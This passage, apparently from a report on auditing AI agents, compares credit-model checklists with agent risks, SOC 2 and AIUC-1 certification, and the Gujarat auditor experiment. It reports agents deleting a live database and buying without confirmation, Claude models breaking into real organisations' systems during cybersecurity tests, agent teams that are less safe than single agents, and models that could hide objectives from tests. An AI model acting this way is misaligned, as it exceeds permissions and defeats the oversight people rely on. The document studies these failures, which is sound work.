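| Training-data privacy | Personal records that outsiders can extract from the model | The same problem in the underlying language model | Data that the agent reads at work and sends to the wrong person |
| Named human overseer | That nobody is responsible for reviewing refusals | That nobody is responsible for the agent | Whether the overseer can stop a payment in time |

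Every checklist item detects something in the agent, but one fraudulent $500,000 payment among thousands of invoices would barely change a fairness ratio or an accuracy score.

### Accuracy and the cost of mistakes

Each wrong credit score leads to one wrong loan or refusal, so a bank learns a lot from the share of scores that are right. An agent's mistakes vary much more in how much harm they do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an average success rate doesn't distinguish a formatting error from a deleted file. They cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

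An average also hides whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, calculate its success rate p, and average the following over all tasks:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Suppose an agent always succeeds on the same 80 invoices out of 100 and always fails on the other 20. Its accuracy is 80% and its consistency is 1. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every invoice has the same accuracy, but its consistency is only (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The company can give the first agent's 20 failures to a clerk, but with the second agent the clerk has to check all 100 invoices because the failures are random.

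Rabanser and colleagues also measure robustness to harmless changes. If the payment agent handles 90% of invoices correctly, but only 72% after a supplier changes its date format, it keeps 0.72 / 0.90 = 80% of its accuracy. The team tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy had risen much more.

They report safety separately from their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their twelve metrics don't cover deliberate attacks, so an agent could do well on all of them and still obey an instruction hidden in an invoice.

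### Explanations of a score and of a long task

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested SHAP and LIME feature explanations on models that sorted job advertisements into IT and non-IT jobs. When they altered the data slightly, a simple model's ranking of important words stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order). A neural network's ranking was less stable, at 0.61.

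They then studied an agent handling airline customers' requests. They reduced each attempt to six yes-or-no marks, such as whether the agent had kept to its plan, and used SHAP to find out which marks best predicted failure. This gave a sensible ranking of errors across all attempts, but it couldn't locate the mistake in any one of them. To do that, an investigator needs an execution trace, a record of each action the agent took and what happened next. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) observes that developers already use traces to find faults, and proposes using them to explain an agent's decisions to users as well.

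A template that asks only for "an explanation method" accepts either kind. The EU AI Act doesn't settle the matter, since it gives no specific technique for achieving explainability in an audit, according to Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*

### Privacy beyond the training data

Language models can memorise personal details from their training data and repeat them, and many privacy checks test for this. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) lists it as one of five kinds of privacy incident. The others are exposing users' chats through a provider, leaking data that an agent has retrieved, inferring private facts from innocent material, and gathering scattered public facts about a person.

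A review of 1,322 research papers from 2016 to 2025 found that 92% concerned memorised training data or the protection of chats. Less than 8% dealt with the other three kinds of incident, including leaks by agents. These figures measure researchers' attention, not how often each kind of incident happens, but they help explain why a template writer would find more methods for testing a model's memory than an agent's conduct.

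*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) emphasises that an agent can leak data at any step of a task. The payment agent might put a supplier's bank details into a web search and then write a harmless report, so a check of the report would miss the leak.

Checking each tool separately can also miss privacy leaks. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines cases in which an agent can work out a sensitive fact by combining results from several tools, even though no single tool returns it. For example, an expense claim, a calendar and a clinic's invoice might together reveal that an employee is ill.

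### What agents add

Security specialists have published long lists of threats to agents. Five risks account for much of the difference between the payment agent and a credit-scoring model.

Prompt injection is one of these risks. The credit model reads numbers from fields that the bank has defined, so an applicant has little opportunity to insert an instruction. A language model that reads CVs is more exposed. The payment agent has to read text from outsiders to do its job.

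Excessive permissions can turn a small fault into a large loss. An agent that can pay up to $500 and one that can empty the account might use the same model and get the same test results. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its work. After interviewing 18 senior practitioners, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) hypothesised in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* that an organisation's safeguards have to match the authority it gives its AI. They say others still need to test this.

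A check can be a poor match for an AI agent even when the company has named an overseer. If a payment agent handles 600 invoices a day and the overseer spends one minute on each, she needs ten hours a day, so she may review just a small sample.

Errors can also compound over many steps. If each step has a 99% chance of success and any error spoils the task, an agent will complete a 50-step task only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Real agents may do better because they can correct some mistakes, or worse because an early mistake can make later ones more likely.

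Chaduvula and colleagues found some evidence of this when they tested o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, as an agent on 50 airline tasks. Another model was used to label errors in the traces, and it flagged the agent as having lost track of the situation in 53% of failed attempts and 19% of successful ones. Only about 16 attempts were flagged for this problem, and the researchers compared six kinds of error, so chance may explain part of the difference. The pattern did not appear in 33 web-browsing tasks, but the agent succeeded on only two of those.

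A model or prompt update can change all of these results. A bank usually knows when it has retrained its credit model, but a company that rents a language model may depend on its supplier to announce changes.

The remaining risk comes from other agents. A company might split the payment work among three agents, with one reading invoices, another matching them to orders and a third paying them. It could test each agent separately and still not know how the three behave together.

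### When safe agents form a less safe team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical rules less well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, looked for the reason.

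Researchers gave the same programming task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders. Every agent in a team used the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders couldn't message one another. They repeated this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. The average cost would then be at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445, so the agents had to choose between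 safety and cost.

The other task was to build a program that recommended 50 news articles. The agents had to keep misinformation to 5% of the list while attracting at least five million views, which was also impossible with the articles available. The table shows how far the teams' average safety scores fell below those of single agents. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the hospital task and the share of articles free of misinformation in the news task.

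| Claude model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 points | 16.6 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 points | 12.0 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 points | 14.6 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 points | 13.8 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company that tested a team built on Sonnet 4.6 with the sepsis task would have found almost no problem. It could have inferred very little from that result about how a team built on Mythos Preview would do, or how the Sonnet 4.6 team would do on the news task.

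Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a Claude model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. In the sepsis task, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on average. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to about 4 points, so the behaviours explained 84% of the gap. In the news task they explained only 16%, and that could be due to chance.

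The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so it is reasonable to conclude that working in a team caused the lower scores. But they only observed the three behaviours, so the 84% is weaker evidence about the cause.

Some of the failed remedies are familiar from auditing. In several versions, a reviewer had to approve each coder's part before the coder could finish. This didn't reliably close the gap, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only in some cases.

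In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and put one coder in charge of its safety, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams' scores back to the single agents' range in the sepsis task. In the news task, it brought them within a few points of the single agents' scores for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

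The study doesn't show how often teams are less safe. The researchers chose tasks on which the earlier study had already found a gap, and designed the two programming tasks so that the goals conflicted. When the task was to write consulting proposals, they found a clear gap with Opus 4.1 but smaller ones with most other models. They tested only Claude models, with support from an Anthropic fellowship programme. Still, the results are good evidence that a company should test the complete team with the model it will use.

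### A test that was connected to the internet

An evaluation can also rest on a wrong assumption about the environment it runs in. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had disclosed three of them in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

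In these tests, a model had to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. The same outside partner built all of the tests.

| What the prompts told the models | What was true |
|---|---|
| The exercise was a simulation | The models could reach real organisations' systems |
| They had no access to the internet | A configuration mistake had left the connection open |

The prompts also didn't define which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic writes that its pre-release testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

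The testers' mistake made the access possible, but Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, partly because they ignored evidence that the systems were real. Better isolation would have prevented these incidents but would not have corrected the models' behaviour.

Anthropic made a related error when it looked for further cases. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of tests that were also connected to the internet, and the fourth incident occurred in that set.

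A threat model for the test itself might have listed "the test machine can't reach the internet" as an assumption. Someone could then have checked this before each run by trying to open an outside web page from the machine.

### Fragile assurance

A suitable test would find the problem with a hidden invoice instruction or an open internet connection. Some claims about frontier models, the most capable AI models, are harder to test, such as claims that a model has no hidden objectives, won't deceive people and won't escape human control. Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs, an AI research lab, argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that behavioural tests can't establish such claims because they look only at what a system puts out or does.

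A safety claim is called fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't justify inferring the claim from the test results. A fragile claim may still be true, and it doesn't necessarily create false assurance, since a buyer who knows how weak the evidence is can limit her confidence.

The main argument is that a model that conceals an objective during tests would leave the same test record as one that never had the objective. A pass would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1.

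*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) develops a formal version of this argument and compares it with ordinary software testing. A tester who sees only a program's inputs and outputs can't be certain about paths the tests didn't exercise. More tests of the same kind may not help if a model behaves differently once it recognises a test. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this change in behaviour is often hard to detect from a model's outputs alone.

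The argument is strongest if concealment is perfect. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a hidden objective, and a model with one would reveal it in 30% of evaluations. If models without one always pass, a pass lowers the chance to about 3.6%. Repeating the evaluation would lower it further only if a model that hid its objective the first time would sometimes reveal it later, and nobody knows how often a capable model would.

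### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu then compare these claims with what outside evaluators can see. They rank access on a five-level scale that runs from testing a model's behaviour, through reading documents about it and seeing some of its internals, to full access and beyond. For each law or policy, they estimate the level of access its evidence would require and the level that independent evaluators routinely get. They call the difference the audit gap.

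Their inventory has 21 rows. Seventeen are laws and policies from 13 jurisdictions, and four are there for comparison, including a California bill that the governor vetoed. They examine seven of the 21 closely:

- For the EU AI Act's rules on the most powerful general-purpose models, South Korea's AI law, India's guidelines, the Council of Europe's convention and the OECD's recommendation, they judge that better access arrangements could close the gap.
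- Singapore's AI Verify has the smallest gap, because it mostly asks for things that outsiders can test.
- California's SB-53 has the largest, because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would require access that evaluators don't currently have at scale.

These ratings involve a lot of judgment. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Their rating of SB-53 is open to question. Their table lists behavioural tests and documents as the evidence the law generally assumes, and both are near the bottom of their scale. The gap is large only if the law is read as requiring proof about a model's internals, but by their account SB-53 relies on disclosure and incident reports.

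Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that human overseers should be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but it sets no standard for how accurately an explanation must reflect what happened inside the system. Under a permissive reading, a provider could therefore comply by supplying a chart of the words said to have most influenced the output, even if the chart were misleading.

Seth and Sankarapu want regulators to keep behavioural tests, which they accept are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias, robustness to specified changes, or whether a model has a certain capability. Whether the payment agent obeys instructions in a varied set of invoices is one of these narrower claims. The company's failure to test it is an ordinary mismatch, which the company could fix without looking inside the model.

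One proposal for checking claims about a model's hidden properties is to expand the voluntary access that some developers already give evaluators to include evidence from the model's internals. One technique is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. In one study, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Researchers have also tested such methods in blind audits of models with planted objectives. But outside evaluators usually lack the access these techniques need.

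### The defence of behavioural evaluation

Defenders of behavioural evaluation argue that regulators can act on evidence short of proof. In aviation and medicine, regulators accept estimates of the likelihood of failure, supported by a structured safety argument. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand failures in aircraft and medical devices much better than failures in AI models, and that physics and chemistry limit what aircraft and medical devices can do. This distinction is fair, but it is a reason to make estimates for AI models more cautious, not to dismiss behavioural evidence.

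Behavioural tests also have practical advantages. Cen and Alur argued for standard tests on the grounds that an auditor can repeat the same procedure whenever a developer changes the model. Gathering evidence from a model's internals may require new work after each change, and some methods for interpreting internals have done worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this weakness and therefore propose a voluntary pilot instead of a legal requirement.

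Seth and Sankarapu give more weight to the objection that evidence from inside a model could also create false confidence. A developer might train a model to produce the pattern that a probe detects without making the model any safer. They would combine probes with two other kinds of internal evidence, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

Anthropic's investigation gives the defenders some support. Its staff relied mainly on the models' actions and written reasoning, and on rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Analysing the models' internals produced only weak evidence of anything further. Behavioural evidence may therefore be more informative when investigators can change a situation and see whether the model acts differently. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release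 without internal evidence.

Other researchers want to limit the harm a model can do whatever its objectives are, so that knowing those objectives matters less. For example, a company needs less confidence in an agent's motives if a person has to approve every payment the agent makes to a new bank account. Many such arrangements also use monitors to catch harmful actions. However, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

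## Who chooses the scope, the auditor and the tests

A company that buys an AI agent can rarely test it this closely, so it relies on a report or certificate that the vendor supplies. The vendor has usually decided which of its systems the audit covers, and it has also hired the auditor. Either decision can leave the buyer's main risk unexamined, even if every sentence in the report is true.

### How a SOC 2 report is made

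SOC 2 replaced an older kind of report that gave vendors even more freedom to choose what was audited. In 1992 the AICPA, the accountants' institute that now sets the SOC 2 criteria, issued SAS 70, a standard for examining service companies whose work could affect their customers' financial statements. Customers later began asking for SAS 70 reports as proof of security, and vendors advertised them that way. But SAS 70 prescribed no controls, so the vendor chose which ones to include and the auditor examined only those. Zeltser, in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, recalls that in 2010 the research firm Gartner called the widespread misuse of these reports "deceptive and harmful".

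The AICPA began replacing SAS 70 that year. SOC 2 has prescribed criteria, and the provider's managers have to vouch for the report's claims in writing. The provider still makes most of the decisions:

1. It draws the system boundary, which determines the products and processes that the report covers.
2. It picks any categories beyond security.
3. It chooses the period over which the auditor will observe the controls.
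4. It describes its own controls and how they meet each criterion.
5. It hires an accounting firm, which examines those controls and gives an opinion.

Zeltser thinks providers have an incentive to leave their weakest processes outside the boundary and to choose examination periods that exclude times when they know something went wrong. He also thinks auditors who work quickly and keep clients happy win repeat business. The AICPA has responded by listing common faults in these examinations and having other accountants review firms' SOC work, but Zeltser knows of no firm that has been disciplined for a lax examination. His account draws on his own experience and conversations with other security chiefs, so it doesn't show how often providers draw the boundary in bad faith.

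It makes sense for the provider to draw the boundary because it knows its own systems best. Vendors under the Common Criteria write their own security targets for the same reason. A provider may also have an innocent reason for a narrow boundary, for example if a new product has not run long enough for an auditor to observe its controls. The report states the boundary, so a buyer who reads it can see what the auditor examined.

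### An accurate report about the wrong product

Suppose a vendor sells a document storage service and has recently added the payment agent. A customer who wants the agent asks for a SOC 2 report and receives one that is accurate throughout.

| Choice | What the vendor chose | What the customer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| System | The storage service | The payment agent |
| Categories | Security and confidentiality | Processing integrity as well, which includes whether somebody authorised a payment |
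| Period | January to June | The agent in November, running on a newer model |
| Controls | Staff logins, encryption and backups | A limit on what an email can make the agent do |

The auditor may have done excellent work on the storage service, but if the customer's purchasing department records only that the vendor has a SOC 2 report, nobody will notice that the report covers another product.

Moving the boundary to include the agent would fix only the problem in the first row. The auditor could still check which of the vendor's staff can log in to the agent, find that the control works, and never send the agent a hostile invoice. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to ask which systems and processes the vendor excluded, and vendors to design their controls around the product and its threat model instead of "a default compliance template". A buyer can find the exclusions by reading the report,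 but has to persuade the vendor to design its controls this way.

### Auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when companies no longer choose their own auditors. Highly polluting factories there had to commission an environmental audit every year. A private auditor visited each factory three times a year, measured pollution in its air and water, and sent the results to the state regulator.

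This system had strict rules on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about 24,000 rupees. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

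The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random and, with the regulator, changed four things over two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. It averaged 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
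3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants still under the usual system. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit. The figures for auditors and for the reformed system are calculated from the researchers' regression estimates.

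| System | According to auditors | According to repeat readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The reforms therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the usual system, auditors seem to have invented figures just good enough to pass. They reported airborne particle levels between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

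Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the reformed system, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much more a buyer or regulator could learn from a pass under the reformed system. The estimate assumes that the repeat readings were correct and that auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit. Under the usual system, 44.3% of readings were over the limit and 28.8% were over the limit but passed, so auditors passed 65% of the excessive readings. The likelihood ratio for a pass was therefore 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5. Under the reformed system, the corresponding figures were 38.5% and 5.4%, so auditors passed 14% of the excessive readings and the ratio was about 7.

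Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants under the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the usual system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

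The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomize them separately from the other changes.

### What an honest auditor would still miss

The Gujarat auditors gave false readings of pollutants that mattered. The engineers who checked their readings measured the same pollutants at the same places. If a plant had released a poison that was not on the official list, an honest auditor would have had no reason to report it, and the engineers' repeat visit would have confirmed the audit.

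Randomly assigned auditors would also keep confirming the five items on the payment agent's checklist. The Gujarat reforms are therefore a good remedy for false answers and careless work, but not for a checklist that tests for the wrong risks.

Assigning auditors and fixing their fees might help indirectly. An auditor who sees that a SOC 2 boundary excludes the most dangerous product has little reason to object if the client can replace her next year. An assigned auditor on a fixed fee could object more safely, provided the rules let her comment on the scope. The experiment didn't test this, because regulations set what the auditors had to measure.

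A similar arrangement for AI would also need someone to run the central pool, such as a regulator, an insurer or a group of large customers. In Gujarat, accurate reports mattered because the regulator could fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

### The allegations against Delve

A 2026 dispute about SOC 2 reports raised the question of whether a buyer can tell that a report describes a particular vendor at all. Delve is an American start-up that sells software for preparing for SOC 2 and similar audits. In a piece titled *Delve*, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the company of relying on "pre-populated templates, manual forms, and fabricated evidence" and on auditors who approved reports without proper checks. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026),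 published in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, describes the writer as a former client.

Delve's accuser alleged that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* repeats this count but is a weak source, because the company behind the blog is a partner of Drata, one of Delve's competitors. According to the business magazine Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the accuser also alleged that every report used identical wording to describe how well a certain security procedure worked.

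Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it doesn't issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. In a blog post of 20 March, Delve said some similarities are expected because most compliance software lets clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards. It called its templates "starting points only", which customers have to review, change and complete. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that used fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context.

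Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. One of the founders described this as "parting ways". The removal doesn't show whether the allegations are true. The Tech's article of 9 April 2026 mentions no criminal charge, lawsuit or official finding, so the accusations remain one anonymous person's claims, which the company disputes.

Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud if honest reports based on the same template would look almost as similar. Hundreds of small software companies could easily have the same list of controls, and auditors may use a stock sentence whenever a control passes. The allegation that somebody fabricated the evidence is much more serious, and to test it an investigator would have to compare the reports with what each company did, for instance by looking for the login records that an auditor supposedly examined.

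Low prices don't prove that somebody skipped the work either. Captain Compliance writes that Delve's customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package that included a SOC 2 Type 2 report. In Gujarat, the researchers could compare the price of an audit with an estimate of its cost. Without a similar estimate for Delve, its prices may have been low because software made the work cheaper.

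If the allegations are true, the main problem was false answers, and independent checks like those used in Gujarat would be a good remedy. If Delve's explanation is right, the case is closer to a mismatch, since many different companies would have started from one set of controls and some may have changed them very little. Either way, a customer who read one of these reports may have learned little about the vendor it named. Customers can guard against this by looking for details that couldn't appear in another company's report, such as product names, test dates and any exceptions the auditor found.

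Some of the people affected may never see a report. According to The Tech, Delve's clients include firms that process health data protected by US federal law. IANS Research says companies that relied on a flawed certification may face liability themselves. According to the legal blog Workplace Privacy Report, the dispute is a lesson for organisations that use SOC 2 reports to vet vendors, whatever the outcome.

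### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

SOC 2 wasn't written for AI agents. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded start-up, launched a certificate for them called AIUC-1. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls correspond to threats in public catalogues, including OWASP's list for agents.

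A vendor that wants the certificate chooses an audit firm, which collects evidence and writes the report. AIUC runs the technical tests itself and repeats them every quarter between the annual audits. To be useful, these tests have to include attacks, since AIUC-1 covers risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions.

This is a large improvement on the five-item template. Quarterly tests also reduce the risk of an outdated result after a model update. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so *What to Make of AIUC-1* advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test. It also advises them to look closely at the safety and society controls, some of which a vendor can satisfy with documents alone.

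A list written for agents can still miss a risk specific to one agent. The payment agent's threat model included a thief who takes over a supplier's real mailbox and sends new bank details. That email contains no hidden instruction and looks like ordinary business. An agent could resist every prompt injection in a test and still send the money to the thief. To catch this, the tester has to know that the agent pays suppliers and can change where the money goes.

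In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so each vendor can choose what to submit for certification, including the tools and data the agent uses and the setting it runs in. A vendor could certify an agent that only reads invoices and sell one that also pays them. Zeltser also objects that the vendor picks the auditor, as it does for SOC 2, and that auditors compete for repeat business.

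He is most concerned that AIUC has a role at almost every stage. It writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certification makes possible. The table compares this with SOC 2 and the Gujarat experiment.

| Question | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 | Gujarat experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | The AICPA | AIUC | State authorities |
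| Who sets the scope? | The provider | The vendor | State authorities |
| Who picks the auditor? | The provider | The vendor | The researchers, at random |
| Who carries out the tests? | The auditor | AIUC | The auditor |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | Other accountants review audit firms | AIUC accredits audit firms | Independent engineers repeat 20% of the readings |

Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. If AIUC tests strictly, it could lose a certificate fee and an insurance customer.

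### Whether insurance makes the tests stricter

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused a loss. A rating agency, by contrast, usually loses only its reputation when a bond it rated highly goes bad. An insurer also learns from claims which failures its tests missed. If many customers use the same underlying model, a single flaw could lead to many claims at once, which gives the insurer another reason to look for it.

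The strength of the incentive depends on the policy. In the earlier estimate, the payment agent has a 10% chance each year of losing $500,000 to injected instructions. Suppose its owner has a policy that pays at most $100,000, and a more thorough test would cost $8,000 and lead to repairs that halve the chance of the loss. (These figures are illustrative, and the policy is not one of AIUC's.)

| | Expected loss before the test | Expected loss after the test | Saving |
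|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| The insurer | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The test is well worth its cost, but an insurer that had to pay for it would lose $3,000. If the policy covered the full $500,000, the insurer would save $25,000 and have a good reason to run the test. The insurer would save nothing if the agent's owner bought the certificate without the insurance.

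Insurance also does little about losses that the policy excludes. A competitor that gets a supplier's price list harms the supplier, who may have no claim against anyone. And an insurer can respond to a risky agent by raising the premium instead of refusing the certificate, in which case a buyer who sees the certificate wouldn't know that the vendor was paying more.

AIUC's argument is therefore strongest for large, fully insured losses and weakest for harm to outsiders. The company could support it by publishing how often certified agents lead to claims and how large the policies are. Claims data would cover only insured agents, though, and researchers would still need to compare certified agents with similar uncertified ones. Until such figures exist, a buyer who has confirmed that the tested agent is the one on offer can treat AIUC-1 as evidence that somebody tested it against attacks.

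### The accountants' plans for AI

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA announced a partnership with AIUC. The partners describe their assurance certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

The partnership may weaken one of Zeltser's objections, that AIUC-1 counts as a standard only on AIUC's own authority. The AICPA has decades of experience setting rules for auditors. But its members include accountants who could earn fees from the new work, so its support isn't entirely disinterested. How independent the audits are will depend on whether AIUC continues to run the tests and sell the insurance, and on who decides which agent an audit covers.

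The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria. Its draft would merge overlapping criteria, drop some that are no longer necessary and add requirements in areas that need more attention. It also contains new points of focus, which are matters for a provider and its auditor to consider under a criterion. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, lists the ones that concern AI:

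- AI governance
- monitoring of models
- prompt manipulation
- data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from
- disclosure that AI generated an output
- management of training data
- risks from automated decisions

The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though providers may adopt them earlier.

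The point on prompt manipulation would be the most useful addition for the payment agent, because it would give an auditor a reason to ask what happens when an email contains instructions. However, points of focus under the existing criteria are guidance, not separate requirements, and a provider could respond with a written policy instead of a test. Umesh reports no change to who draws the boundary or hires the auditor, so a provider could still leave its agent outside the boundary and get an accurate report under the new criteria without anyone considering prompt manipulation of that agent.

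### Compulsory audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to pass a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

A developer will no longer be able to avoid an unfavourable audit by not commissioning one. Compulsory audits also reduce adverse selection, which Edelman found among websites with a voluntary privacy seal, because good and bad developers both have to take part. But the duty falls on companies that develop the most advanced models. A business that builds a payment agent on one of those models will still have to arrange its own tests, and an audit of the developer can't show whether that agent has permission to empty a bank account.

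Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, annual and done by officially certified outside firms. Under the usual system, auditors still falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The experiment greatly reduced that share by changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors. Illinois could have the same problem if developers choose and pay their auditors and nobody repeats a sample of the work. If auditors also judge each developer only against safety commitments the developer wrote, an honest audit could miss a danger that the developer never mentioned.

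## When a generic checklist works

A fixed checklist written by an outsider prevents a developer from leaving out whatever would be hardest to meet, which it could do if it wrote its own safety commitments. A manager who skips a required item also can't easily claim that her threat model made it unnecessary.

Fixed lists also help honest people, who forget routine precautions when they are busy with an unusual danger. The company with the payment agent might spend a month on hidden text in invoices and never cancel a former contractor's login. Suppose a careful team has a 10% chance of overlooking each of ten routine precautions. If the oversights are independent, the team will miss at least one about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A ten-line list reminding the team of these precautions takes a few minutes to read.

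A checklist also lets a few specialists do part of the work once for thousands of companies. This keeps costs low, sets a minimum standard for all of them and makes vendors easier to compare. It is harder to establish how much harm a checklist prevents, and some of the best evidence comes from operating rooms.

### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which a surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, the team checks the patient's identity, counts the sponges and makes sure the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.

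*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports patient outcomes at eight hospitals around the world before and after each hospital introduced the checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compares 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after adoption.

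| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
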